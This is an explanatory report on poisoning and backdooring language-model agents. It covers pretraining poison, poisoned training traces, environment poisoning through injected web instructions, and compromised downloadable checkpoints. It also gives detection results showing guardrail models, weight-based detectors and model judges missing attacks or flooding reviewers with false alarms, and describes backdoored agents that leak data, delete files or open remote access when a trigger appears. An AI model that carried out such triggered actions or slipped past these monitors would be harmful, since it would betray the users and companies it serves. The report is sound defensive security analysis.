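The team also tested lower doses of rare-string poison in the largest model, with one run at each level. At 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, the 32-try rate fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, a slight rise that Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. That 1.4% is about 14 of 1,000 requests, and the single-try rate was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 answers. The same model gave no hits on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but one run can't establish how large it is.

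Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. In the command-line agents, the same number gave a success rate of 0.0% in all five runs, which covered the ordinary trigger at every model size and the rare string at the two smaller sizes. The ordinary trigger also left no backdoor in the finished agents at 2,500 documents, although the team tested that number only in the two smaller models. A backdoor that has to survive post-training and produce an exact command seems to need far more poisoned documents than one that only has to make a pretrained model output gibberish.

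### How the backdoor came through clean training

The clean training exposed the backdoor more than it removed it. Immediately after pretraining, the ordinary trigger's 32-try success rate in the largest model averaged 30.2%, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after the first clean stage and barely changed in the other two. With the rare string as the trigger, the average rose from 0.4% to 13.1%, then ended at 10.5%. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model seldom produces any usable command because it hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives and answers requests. A developer who looks for backdoors only right after pretraining may therefore find nothing.

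The form of the poison mattered. The imitation chat transcripts resembled the agent's work more closely than the prose did, yet in the largest model they gave final rates of only 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suspect that transcripts teach a habit of replying, which later conversations overwrite, while prose teaches something more like a belief about what a situation calls for. Clean training shows the agent how to use its tools and never contradicts that belief. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it separately.

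In other experiments, clean fine-tuning has weakened backdoors more. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned a backdoor into finished models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. It fired on all 100 test cases. After clean fine-tuning on recordings of software work, it fired on 8%, 20% and 7% of them. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks then barely changed the figures, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. Because Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor after pretraining, the comparison with Hu's models is loose. Pretraining poison may be harder to remove, or the first clean stage may simply have had two opposite effects in Hu's models, teaching them the format while weakening the backdoor.

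Both teams found, however, that reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoor. A likely reason is that the practice tasks did not contain the trigger, so the agent never took the attacker's action during training and the grader had nothing to penalise.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) studied a planted behaviour that happened to earn the agent a higher score. Before clean reinforcement learning, it appeared in 0–0.2% of answers; afterwards, it appeared in 40–98% of answers to the kinds of prompt used in training. The team planted the behaviour through fine-tuning data, did not test pretraining data, and saw no such increase at a lower poison rate. Hu's payload did nothing to complete the user's task, so it presumably earned no reward and would not have been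 strengthened this way.

Hu and colleagues also did little post-training. For their largest model, the three clean stages took a total of about 100 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,700 for pretraining. They left out midtraining and say nobody knows how it affects poisoning. NVIDIA's midtraining recipe used up to five times as many tokens as Hu's entire pretraining. That much carefully chosen data might gradually remove a backdoor, or it might have very little effect if none of it relates to the trigger.

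### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Hu and colleagues report that attack success rises with model size in every configuration, with no sign of levelling off. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested.

The averages for prose poison rise with each increase in model size. The evidence is strongest for the ordinary trigger in the largest model, where the lowest run (87.9%) was higher than the highest run at 1.7 billion parameters (83.5%). Elsewhere, runs from different sizes overlap. With the ordinary trigger, one of the smallest models reached 30.6%, while one model nearly three times its size reached only 24.4%. With the rare string, the highest middle-sized run was above the lowest large one. Transcript poison with the rare string averaged 0.0% in the finished agents at all three sizes, so it shows no trend there.

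One pair of lower-dose runs contradicts the upward trend with model size. After training on 50,000 documents of rare-string poison, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 20.8% and the 4-billion-parameter model 0.8%. The smaller model was trained on less clean text, so its poison rate was higher, at 0.025% against 0.01%. Still, the two results should have been close if the number of documents decided the outcome, and the larger model's should have been higher if size made models more vulnerable. The main runs varied widely between seeds, so chance could account for much of this difference, and equally for some of the upward trend.

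Larger models can also learn backdoors from pretraining data. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of open French and English models, describes a harmless backdoor that the developers planted for other researchers to study. A trigger made the models switch from English to French or German. They were trained on between 2 and 4 trillion tokens, including 25,600 poisoned examples for each language. The switch worked about 90% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 98–99% of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion. The largest is six times the size of Hu's largest model, and all three were trained on at least 20 times as much text. But changing language is a much simpler behaviour than writing an attacker's command, and the developers reported no test of whether the backdoor survived post-training.

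Other studies are less clear about the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues found that their larger models were no safer than their smaller ones, and described earlier evidence on how well poisoning survives post-training as inconclusive. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but saw no clear pattern with size in their other attacks. The three models that Zhan and colleagues tested show no steady trend either, though the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, which makes it harder to compare the models by size.

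These results give no reason to think that size protects a model, but they do not yet support a forecast for models hundreds of times larger than Hu's. Hu and colleagues call scale the most consequential open question, and say that answering it would take more computing power than they had.

They also tested only one payload, a fixed string that the model could memorise. They do not know whether an attacker could plant an action that adapts to the situation, such as a subtle flaw written to suit each program a coding agent edits. Diverting one of our pump maker's orders would take this kind of adaptation, because the purchasing agent would have to fill in a plausible product, quantity and price rather than repeat a memorised line.

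### What the results mean for filters

A developer might search the pretraining data for odd strings and for text that looks like a chat transcript to keep such poison out. A transcript filter would mostly catch the weaker poison, since the prose versions worked far better with both triggers. A search for strange characters could find the rare-string documents, but the ordinary trigger contains none. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already argued that poison in plain English, such as false claims about products, would probably pass most filters. They thought filters for toxic or unpredictable text had a better chance of catching harmful answers and gibberish.

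Hu and colleagues added their documents to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it, so they did not test whether the poison would get through filters, or whether an attacker could get it onto the web and into a crawl. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13% chance of success per page for planted comments. At that rate, placing 500,000 documents would take attempts on about 385 million pages, and placing 2,500 would take about 1.9 million. An attacker who publishes whole pages on their own sites would face different odds, but 0.1% of a corpus is still a lot of text for an outsider to place.

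Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison, though their figures for the rare string are somewhat more encouraging. Cutting the dose to a tenth reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%, so a filter that removed 90% of the poisoned documents might have prevented most of the successful attacks. This result comes from one run with the weaker trigger, and nobody has tested the ordinary trigger at intermediate doses in the largest model. The fixed payload might also give a filter something to look for, because the same unfamiliar server address would recur across many documents that otherwise have little in common. Hu and colleagues did not examine this, and the address would stand out much less if it appeared in 2,500 documents rather than half a million.

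Filters on the agent's incoming text have a similar problem. A company could strip a rare string from everything its agent reads and lose nothing, but it can't remove ordinary text from its employees' requests without making the agent less useful. Whatever the trigger, though, the harmful command has to appear in the agent's output before it can run. Hu and colleagues therefore think it more practical to check commands before they run, and to use sandboxes and tight permissions, than to rely on clean data.

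## Poisoned records of agents at work

Poisoning the traces that developers use to fine-tune agents is a more direct attack than planting text on the web. Planted web text works only if a crawler collects it, filters let it through and later training doesn't remove its effect. A fine-tuning set may hold only a few thousand traces, they enter late in training, and each one shows the model exactly what to do in a given situation.

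Boisvert and colleagues first posted their study of this route in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They tested attacks in which someone supplies poisoned traces, publishes a compromised base model, or tampers with the websites or tools an agent uses while a developer is recording the agent.

### Why developers train agents on traces

The web has plenty of text about ordering parts and cancelling bookings, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing these things on a screen. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fara-1.5*, a Microsoft report on a family of web-browsing agents, that human demonstrations are too slow and expensive to fill the gap. Developers therefore have a stronger model, the teacher, attempt many tasks. They record what it sees and does, then train a smaller model, the student, to imitate the recordings. An earlier version of Microsoft's system produced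 checked recordings from live websites for about $1 per task.

Some developers don't even write the tasks. In *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an agent explored a website freely, and a language model then wrote the instruction that each sequence of actions would have fulfilled. The system dropped an exploration when no sensible instruction fit it, without a person having to watch any of the recording. After training on 10,000 of these demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B completed over 16% of the tasks in a standard browsing test, about 15 percentage points more than before.

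Developers now collect records of agents at work on a large scale. Microsoft had collected about 1.57 million recorded steps by May 2026, and its current teacher, built on GPT-5.4, works partly on public websites drawn from a large index. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small agent from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes using both simulated tools and live third-party services. The developers kept the live services for jobs such as web search, because a stored copy can't reproduce results that change from day to day. *ToolSpace* (2026) draws on a public collection called Toucan, which has 1.5 million traces from 495 tool servers. Outsiders therefore write much of what a teacher reads while producing training data.

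### The two test settings

For the tool setting, Boisvert's team used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The agent calls software tools to look up accounts and change orders, and it must follow a written company policy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as the teacher, and GPT-4o played the customers. The team ran 500 shop tasks ten times each and kept 4,000 traces in which the teacher succeeded. They trained Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on these traces and tested them three times on 115 new shop tasks.

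The web setting was WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, including a shop's administration pages. The training data came from Murty's collection, with about 45,000 items, each pairing what the agent saw at one step with what it did next. The student models were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B. The test had 165 tasks.

In both settings, the poisoned agent leaked user data. The shop agent sent a customer's personal details to an outside server and then carried on with the customer's request. The web agent sent out the user's request, which can contain secrets. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin give the example of a product manager who asks for a strategy memo and includes unpublished revenue and margin figures.

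The researchers had given the web agent an extra ability to send data directly to outside addresses, which they consider natural for such agents. Without it, the agent could not have carried out this payload in the same way.

The attack success rate here is based on one try per task, so it is comparable with the single-try figures for the command-line agents in the previous section, but not with their 32-try figures.

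### Poisoned traces from a supplier

In the simplest attack, a dishonest vendor sells traces, or a volunteer contributes them to a public dataset, and some of the traces show an agent leaking data after it encounters the trigger. In the tool setting, the attack never succeeded with 40 poisoned traces (1% of the clean total) but succeeded 97.1% of the time with 100 (2.5%).

The threshold in this experiment therefore lay somewhere between 40 and 100 traces. That is fewer than the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in pretraining, and far fewer than the 750 or more examples that *SilentCall* needed for its hidden tool calls. The three studies used different models, behaviours and definitions of success, so they don't establish a general minimum. Boisvert's team also trained for five passes through the data, so the model could be trained on each poisoned trace five times. Still,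 a vendor who sells the pump maker a few thousand traces would need to corrupt only a small part of them.

The team also tested the shop agents on airline tasks to see whether the backdoor carried over. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Poison rate | 3 billion parameters, shop | 3 billion parameters, airline | 7 billion parameters, shop | 7 billion parameters, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
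| 5% | 47.0% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 82.1% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 36.8% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 54.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

The larger model learned the backdoor from less poison and was much more likely to carry it into the new domain. Two models are too few to show whether size makes agents more vulnerable, but the result is consistent with the pretraining experiment with command-line agents. Because a backdoor can carry over between domains, the pump maker can't assume that a set of traces is safe just because it concerns another business. A purchasing agent trained partly on a shop's customer-service records might leak a supplier's details if the trigger appeared in its new work.

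### Task scores did not reveal the attack

Boisvert and colleagues emphasise that their poisoned agents outperformed the original models. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of shop tasks before fine-tuning and 39.1% after training at a 50% poison rate. They warn of a "perverse incentive", because a developer who compares the two versions would choose the compromised one.

However, the improvement came from the fine-tuning, and the poison may have slightly reduced it. The same model completed 41.7% of the tasks when trained only on clean traces, while the poisoned versions in the table completed between 35.4% and 39.1%. The smaller model completed 36.8% with clean training and between 29.6% and 34.5% with poison. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so most of these gaps could individually be due to chance, but all six poisoned agents scored below their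 clean counterparts.

This is little help to a buyer like the pump maker, which would have no clean version of the dataset to compare with and would see only that its agent had improved a great deal. The web results look similar. Even at a poison rate of 50%, Llama 3.1 8B went from completing 0.6% of tasks to completing 14.4%. That score is not far below what Murty's team got from clean data on the full version of the test.

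All of these agents still failed most of their tasks. An organisation would be unlikely to deploy them, and the experiments don't show how much poisoned data it would take to compromise a much stronger agent.

### A base model that is already compromised

The attacker can also publish a backdoored model and wait for developers to build on it. To imitate this, the researchers trained agents at a 50% poison rate, then fine-tuned them again on clean data, using 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples in the tool setting. The attack success rate stayed above 90% with tools and close to 100% on the web, while the agents got better at their tasks.

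They also tried the cheaper method of training only an adapter. After 500 or 1,000 clean examples, the success rate was still 100%.

These conditions favoured the attacker. A 50% poison rate is extremely high. In the tool setting, the clean fine-tuning of the whole model used one-tenth of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) used for the original poisoning, and made two passes through the data instead of five. Only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline tasks that the team used to test the result, and the rest came from a general collection of tool-use conversations.

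Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, removed most of a backdoor's effect by fine-tuning on clean records of software work. The two results are compatible if light adaptation leaves a backdoor in place and heavier retraining weakens it, though nobody has compared the two methods on the same model. A company that adapts a downloaded model with a few hundred examples should assume that any backdoor is still there. (The section on models offered for download covers other compromised checkpoints.)

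Boisvert's team left out reinforcement learning, which many developers apply after fine-tuning. They expect it would not remove the backdoor, because a grader that checks only whether the agent finished its task would not penalise a leak along the way. A leak doesn't raise the agent's score either, so training would probably not strengthen the backdoor in the way that Lai and colleagues observed.

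### Environment poisoning

Environment poisoning means tampering with the pages or tools an agent uses while a developer records its traces for training. The attacker never touches the dataset and doesn't need to know anyone who works on it. The agent being recorded, called the teacher, reads a hidden instruction, follows it, and then finishes its assigned task. The developer's software stores the whole episode as a success, and the student model trained on it learns to do the same.

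In this experiment, the poison rate was 5% in the tool setting and 2.3% on the web. Training on the resulting traces raised the attack success rate from 17% to 100% with tools and from 41% to 92% on the web. The starting rates presumably reflect agents that obeyed an injected instruction during the test, since an agent that had never trained on the poison would have no other reason to contact the attacker's server. The poisoned shop agent completed 43.8% of its tasks, slightly more than the agent with clean training.

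Developers usually check whether the teacher completed the task in a recorded trace, and these traces pass that check. Some developers check more. Microsoft's system keeps a trace only if three automatic verifiers approve it. The first checks whether the task was done correctly, the second whether the agent took unnecessary steps, and the third whether it consulted the user before an irreversible action. The system also forbids the teacher to create accounts or post messages on live sites. A planted leak might fail the second check as an unnecessary step, but Awadallah and colleagues built the verifiers to improve quality and did not test them against an attacker.

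They also record some traces on imitation websites they built, where outsiders cannot tamper with the pages. These traces made up about 13% of the training mixture, compared with 60% for traces from the web.

The risk to a developer who records a teacher's work on the open web depends on how often the teacher would meet such an instruction and obey it. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Many were unrelated to theft, such as those meant to improve a website's reputation or keep AI systems away from its content. In 5,200 controlled trials with 13 models, smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Models obeyed less often when the page kept its structure.

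Google searched the Common Crawl archive for similar instructions and found few that aimed to steal data. Most of those it found were crude, and some looked like experiments by the website's owner. However, Google saw a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, and it expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated.

A teacher that browses at random is therefore unlikely to collect much poison by accident. If it obeyed an attacker's instruction 8% of the time, it would have to encounter one about 1,250 times to produce 100 poisoned traces. A stronger teacher might obey less often, but an attacker who knew which teacher a developer used could target its weaknesses.

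Someone who runs a tool that developers choose for recording traces is in a much better position, because the developers connect the teacher model to it themselves. Toucan's 1.5 million traces come from 495 servers, an average of about 3,000 per server. If the teacher followed a dishonest operator's instructions 8% of the time, about 240 of those traces would be poisoned. That is more than the 100 that were enough in the tool setting, but only 0.016% of the collection. They could plant a backdoor if the number of poisoned traces matters more than their share, but no one has tested that for traces on this scale.

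A related attack needs no leak. Lai and colleagues first taught a model, Qwen3-8B, to consult a server they controlled. During reinforcement learning, the server added a product recommendation to its answers. The model copied the recommendation along with the correct answer, and training rewarded the whole reply. When asked new questions about which 3D printer to buy, the model named the promoted brand in 7% of its answers at the start of training. By the end, the figure was 68%, even when the model did not contact the server. For a purchasing agent, this would amount to a lasting preference for one supplier. The attack failed on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which recognised the text as advertising and refused to copy it.

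### Guardrail models

A developer might check traces with a guardrail model, a smaller AI model trained to flag dangerous text. In the first version of their study, Boisvert and colleagues screened the training data with two of these, Meta's Llama-Firewall and IBM's Granite Guardian. The models flagged poisoned items about as often as clean ones, or less often, so deleting whatever they flagged would have been no better than deleting items at random. In the later version, the researchers extended the tests to four guardrail models and reported that none detected or prevented the malicious behaviour.

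The team also used Llama-Firewall and Granite Guardian to monitor the finished agents and stop a task whenever they detected something suspicious. In the tool setting, the attack success rate stayed at 100% with either monitor. On the web, for Llama 3.1 8B trained at a 50% poison rate, the rate fell from 100% to 80.9% with Llama-Firewall and to 95.2% with Granite Guardian. After environment poisoning, it fell from 91.7% to 84.6% with Llama-Firewall and was essentially unchanged with Granite Guardian.

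Llama-Firewall had a false-positive rate of only 0.3% to 3.2% on shop tasks, but that is easy to achieve for a detector that hardly flags anything. The researchers attribute its few flags to guardrail models looking at each input or action in isolation, without checking it against what the customer asked for.

### The weight-based detector

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take a different approach that needs no access to the training data. Their detector compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from and looks for the main changes. For each of two weight matrices in every layer, it computes the difference and splits it into separate directions:

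ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and the numbers σᵢ rank these directions by strength. The detector keeps the 20 strongest from each matrix, or 40 per layer. To calibrate, it records how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction on ordinary inputs. It then flags any later input that takes the activity outside the recorded range at any point.

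Zhong and Raghunathan's detector flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered responses from chat models with backdoors, with a false-positive rate below 1%. In Boisvert's tests on agents, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of the clean tool tasks and 100% of the clean web tasks. Because it flagged every web task, whether or not there was an attack, the web result is no evidence that it could recognise the backdoor.

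Boisvert's team blame a mismatch between the calibration data and the agent's work. For the tool test, they had calibrated the detector mostly on general tool-use conversations, so it flagged ordinary airline tasks as abnormal. Zhong and Raghunathan's own bound on false alarms suggests that there was also too little calibration data. They show that if a detector tracks *t* directions and has seen *n* − 1 normal inputs, the chance that it wrongly flags the next normal one is at most about 2*t*/*n*. The bound includes a factor of two because an input can fall above or below the range seen so far in each direction.

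The tool test used 1,000 calibration examples and well over 1,000 directions, so the formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The web test used 10,000 examples and, at the original settings, 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. This gives a limit of about 26%, provided that the agent's work resembles the calibration data. The measured rate of 100% must therefore have had another cause. A mismatch is less obvious in the web test, because the calibration examples came from the same collection of browsing records as the training data. Long web pages may have contributed, since a single word fragment outside the range flags the whole input.

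The detector might do much better if a company calibrated it on several thousand of its own agent's routine tasks, but the researchers did not try this. Other methods that examine weights have had fewer false alarms in different settings, and *Cleaning data and scanning models* covers them.

### Language models as judges

The team also had OpenAI's GPT-5 and its smaller versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, judge the agent's actions as it worked. The table shows their results next to those of the weight-based detector.

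| Detector | Tools: true-positive rate | Tools: false-positive rate | Web: true-positive rate | Web: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the Weights | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 nano | 87.5% | 59.3% | 89.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 89.2% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 0% |

On the web, the two smaller judges did very well. GPT-5 mini caught every attack without a false alarm, while the full GPT-5 missed about 70% of them. With tools, GPT-5 mini missed every attack and flagged nearly nine in ten clean cases. GPT-5 nano caught most attacks but would have interrupted more than half of the agent's legitimate work.

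Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a judge has to understand the whole history of a task, because a call that is normal in one conversation is a leak in another. Their instructions to the judges may also explain part of the gap. They included attempts to smuggle data out in the list of dangers for the web judge, but not in the list for the tool judge. The tool percentages may also rest on few cases, since 87.5% is seven out of eight, for example, and 23.1% is three out of 13. The web results show that a judge can work when it is told what to look for, but the tool results are weaker evidence that judges fail.

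Running a large model on every action is expensive, so a company may reserve it for actions that could do serious harm, such as payments or messages to new addresses.

### How many of the flagged items are poison

Suppose the pump maker has a dataset like the one in the web setting, with 45,000 clean items, and a supplier has added 454 poisoned ones. The poison rate is 1%. The share of flagged items that are really poisoned depends on the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

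share = (TPR × 454) ÷ (TPR × 454 + FPR × 45,000)

If the two rates are equal, 1% of the flagged items are poisoned, the same share as in the whole dataset, and a reviewer who read only those items would find poison no faster than one who opened files at random. The guardrail models performed at roughly this level when they screened the traces.

GPT-5 nano's published rates in the tool setting are better. If it screened this dataset at those rates, it would flag 397 of the 454 poisoned items (87.5%) and about 26,700 of the clean ones (59.3%). Only about one in 68 flagged items would be poisoned, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged item would need more than 11 working weeks to check them all.

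The company could instead delete everything flagged. It would lose more than half of its clean data, and 57 poisoned items would remain. In the tool setting, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 100 almost always worked, so 57 might or might not be enough. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers measured the judge's rates on agents at work, not on stored training data.

Poison is so rare in such a dataset that the false-positive rate matters more than the true-positive rate. A screener that caught every poisoned item and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would produce 454 correct flags and 450 false alarms, which a small team could check in a day or two. GPT-5 mini raised no false alarms in the web test, but with only 165 clean tasks, its true false-positive rate could still be up to about 1.8%, which would mean some 800 false alarms in 45,000 items.

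Lai and colleagues ran into the same problem with real transcripts. They had an AI auditor check a sample of an agent's training runs for signs of their own attack. Even with the best of several sets of instructions, only one of its 22 flags was correct. A guardrail model flagged 13 of 409 responses, and none of them contained the attack. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have found the attack. The pump maker could do something similar before training by listing every outside address in its purchased traces and checking why the agent contacted each one. This would be an easy way to find a leak like the ones in these experiments, but it would miss a poisoned trace in which the agent misuses an approved account or orders from the wrong supplier.

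## Compromised models offered for download

A company can search the traces it buys, but it can't tell what was in a downloaded model's training data by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model.

Suppose the pump maker wants to run a model on its own computers so that it doesn't have to send suppliers' prices to anyone else. Its software team searches a public repository, finds a version of a well-known open model that a stranger has fine-tuned for agent work, and installs it. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted around 2.1 million models on the repository Hugging Face in January 2026, with thousands more added every day. Teams typically decide whether to trust a model by running it on a sample and checking whether the output looks right, according to the security company AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack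 the Linux Kernel*. A backdoored model would pass that check unless the sample contained the trigger.

Boisvert and colleagues included a compromised base model among their three routes into an agent. Whoever publishes such a model has more control than a dishonest trace vendor or someone who plants text on the web, because the publisher chooses all the fine-tuning data and the training method, and can test the result before release. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, notes that this control ends on publication, because the attacker can't choose who downloads the model or which harness they run it in. It adds that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

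### Sleeper Agents and later attempts at removal

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), led by researchers at Anthropic, is the best-known early study of backdoors that survive safety training. The researchers trained language models to behave well in ordinary use and badly when a simple cue appeared. In the coding version, as Syros and colleagues describe it, the model wrote secure code normally but wrote code with security holes when its input contained the cue, such as a particular year.

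Hubinger's team tested whether a developer's usual safety training would remove such a backdoor. They tried fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoor could survive all three. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that they misbehaved less often in tests but kept the backdoor.

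More recent experiments have had more success with removal. Clean fine-tuning on software work removed most of the backdoor that Zhan's team had planted in finished agents. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method for a company that suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The company plants a second backdoor with a trigger of its own choosing, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

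The team tried this on an agent with 8 billion parameters that handled office, banking and everyday tasks. The original backdoors triggered actions such as deleting files, emailing an outsider or transferring money. They worked almost every time the trigger appeared and never without it. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger now set off the defender's planted action. After the retraining step, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

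An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in one model. When a model had two to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. The retraining step still reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions favoured the defender. The experiments used one model, and the attacker's backdoors were not designed to resist later training, though Huang and colleagues cite research on backdoors that are. The defender's triggers also came from the same few families as the attacker's, such as place names and languages. The original backdoor never survived intact when both triggers belonged to the same family, but a real defender would have to guess the family.

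The company also has no direct way to check whether the method worked. Huang and colleagues could measure removal only because they knew the original trigger. They still found traces of the trigger in the internal activity of one cleaned model, although the agent behaved normally.

### The experiment with coding agents

The models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote insecure code that someone else would have had to use before it could do harm. Syros and colleagues studied agents whose harness carries out their actions immediately. Unlike the command-line agent in Hu's experiment, which wrote a single command that nobody ran, these agents worked through programming tasks with many steps. An attack counted as a success only if the harmful action took effect on a test machine.

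The team backdoored two open Qwen models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Both are small enough to run on ordinary hardware, which makes them attractive to a company like the pump maker. The researchers ran the models in three harnesses that programmers commonly use: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi.

Of the three backdoors tested, one deleted the files the agent was working on, another leaked the commands the user typed, and the third gave the attacker remote access to the machine. The trigger was in material the agent read during its work, such as a project file, so an employee could activate the backdoor while making an innocent request.

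The table shows the attack success rates in Claude Code on five well-known software projects that were not used in training. Syros and colleagues state the poison rate relative to the number of clean traces, so 50% means one poisoned trace for every two clean ones.

| Harm | 4 billion parameters, 25% poison | 4 billion parameters, 50% poison | 9 billion parameters, 25% poison | 9 billion parameters, 50% poison |
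|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leaked commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Remote access | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

The study's headline figure of 96.2% is for the smaller model and the leaked commands, after a further round of training. The larger model was more vulnerable in some cases and less in others, so the study does not support the idea that larger models are more vulnerable. On tasks similar to the training data, every version succeeded at least 85.9% of the time.

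The backdoors almost never fired without the trigger. The exception was the larger model with the remote-access backdoor at the higher poison rate. On one of the five projects, it took the attacker's action in 25% of trigger-free trials, which a careful tester might have noticed.

The researchers had built the poisoned traces in Claude Code, but the backdoor also worked in the other harnesses. In a separate comparison, the smaller model's success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in Pi and 37.3% in Codex. The larger model's rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. Syros and colleagues think the rates were lower in Codex because it takes commands in a different form.

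They also made versions that attacked in only one chosen harness. These succeeded in Claude Code 62.8% of the time with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger. The same trigger never worked in Pi. If the pump maker tested a model in one harness and deployed it in another, it could miss a backdoor even if its tests happened to contain the trigger.

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post for security staff that also discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. Three of its five named authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the post should not count as independent confirmation.

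An attacker with access to a checkpoint may not need training data at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that someone could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and that frontier agents can detect such edits. Microsoft has also identified warning signs of poisoned models for use in a scanner, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. (*Cleaning data and scanning models* covers both kinds of detection.)

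### Why this attack needed so much poison

At poison rates up to 10%, the attack never succeeded on an unfamiliar project with either model, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. The team tested these lower rates only with the leaked-commands backdoor in Claude Code.

The dataset has about 2,400 clean traces, so 10% is roughly 240 poisoned ones. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 to make a shop agent leak data almost every time. With 200, their larger model also leaked data in 82.1% of airline tasks, which it had not trained on.

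The kind of test explains part of the difference. Boisvert's main figures come from new tasks in the same shop, so they are closer to Syros's results on familiar tasks. The airline tasks changed the subject, but the agent was still serving a customer by looking things up and changing bookings. When a coding agent opens a new project, nearly everything it reads is different.

Most earlier studies of agent backdoors used simpler models on shorter tasks. Syros and colleagues used recent models that had already gone through extensive post-training and that reason at length before acting. To check whether the older results still hold, they adapted *BadAgent*, a 2024 attack whose developers had reported high success with a small share of poisoned data. Even at a 50% poison rate, the adapted attack succeeded on unfamiliar projects only 1.0% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger.

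The amount of clean data stayed about the same in this study, so the number of poisoned traces and their share rose together, and it isn't clear which made the difference. Souly's experiments separated the two by varying the amount of clean data a hundredfold. Nobody has done that for coding agents, so the 600 poisoned traces that produced the 25% rate might still be enough in a much larger dataset, or they might have no effect.

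Syros and colleagues warn against comparing poison rates across training stages. Hu's rate of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 short documents in a pretraining corpus, while the 25% rate here amounted to about 600 traces.

The attack also required control of the whole fine-tuning process. The researchers chose the traces, decided how the model would learn from them, and then trained it further to repair the damage to its ordinary work. They conclude that a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent takes more than a few poisoned traces. A vendor who slips bad files into another developer's dataset would not control the training. This protects companies that train their own coding agents more than those that download a finished model, because the publisher of a fine-tuned checkpoint controls all of these steps.

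### Benchmark scores after further training

The poisoned fine-tuning made both models worse at ordinary work. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on normal programming tasks to recover the lost performance. They measured the results on two benchmarks, one of terminal tasks and one of real faults in software projects. The attack success rates in this table are for the leaked-commands backdoor.

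| Model | Stage | Terminal tasks | Software faults | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Original model | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4 billion parameters | With backdoor | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | After further training | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
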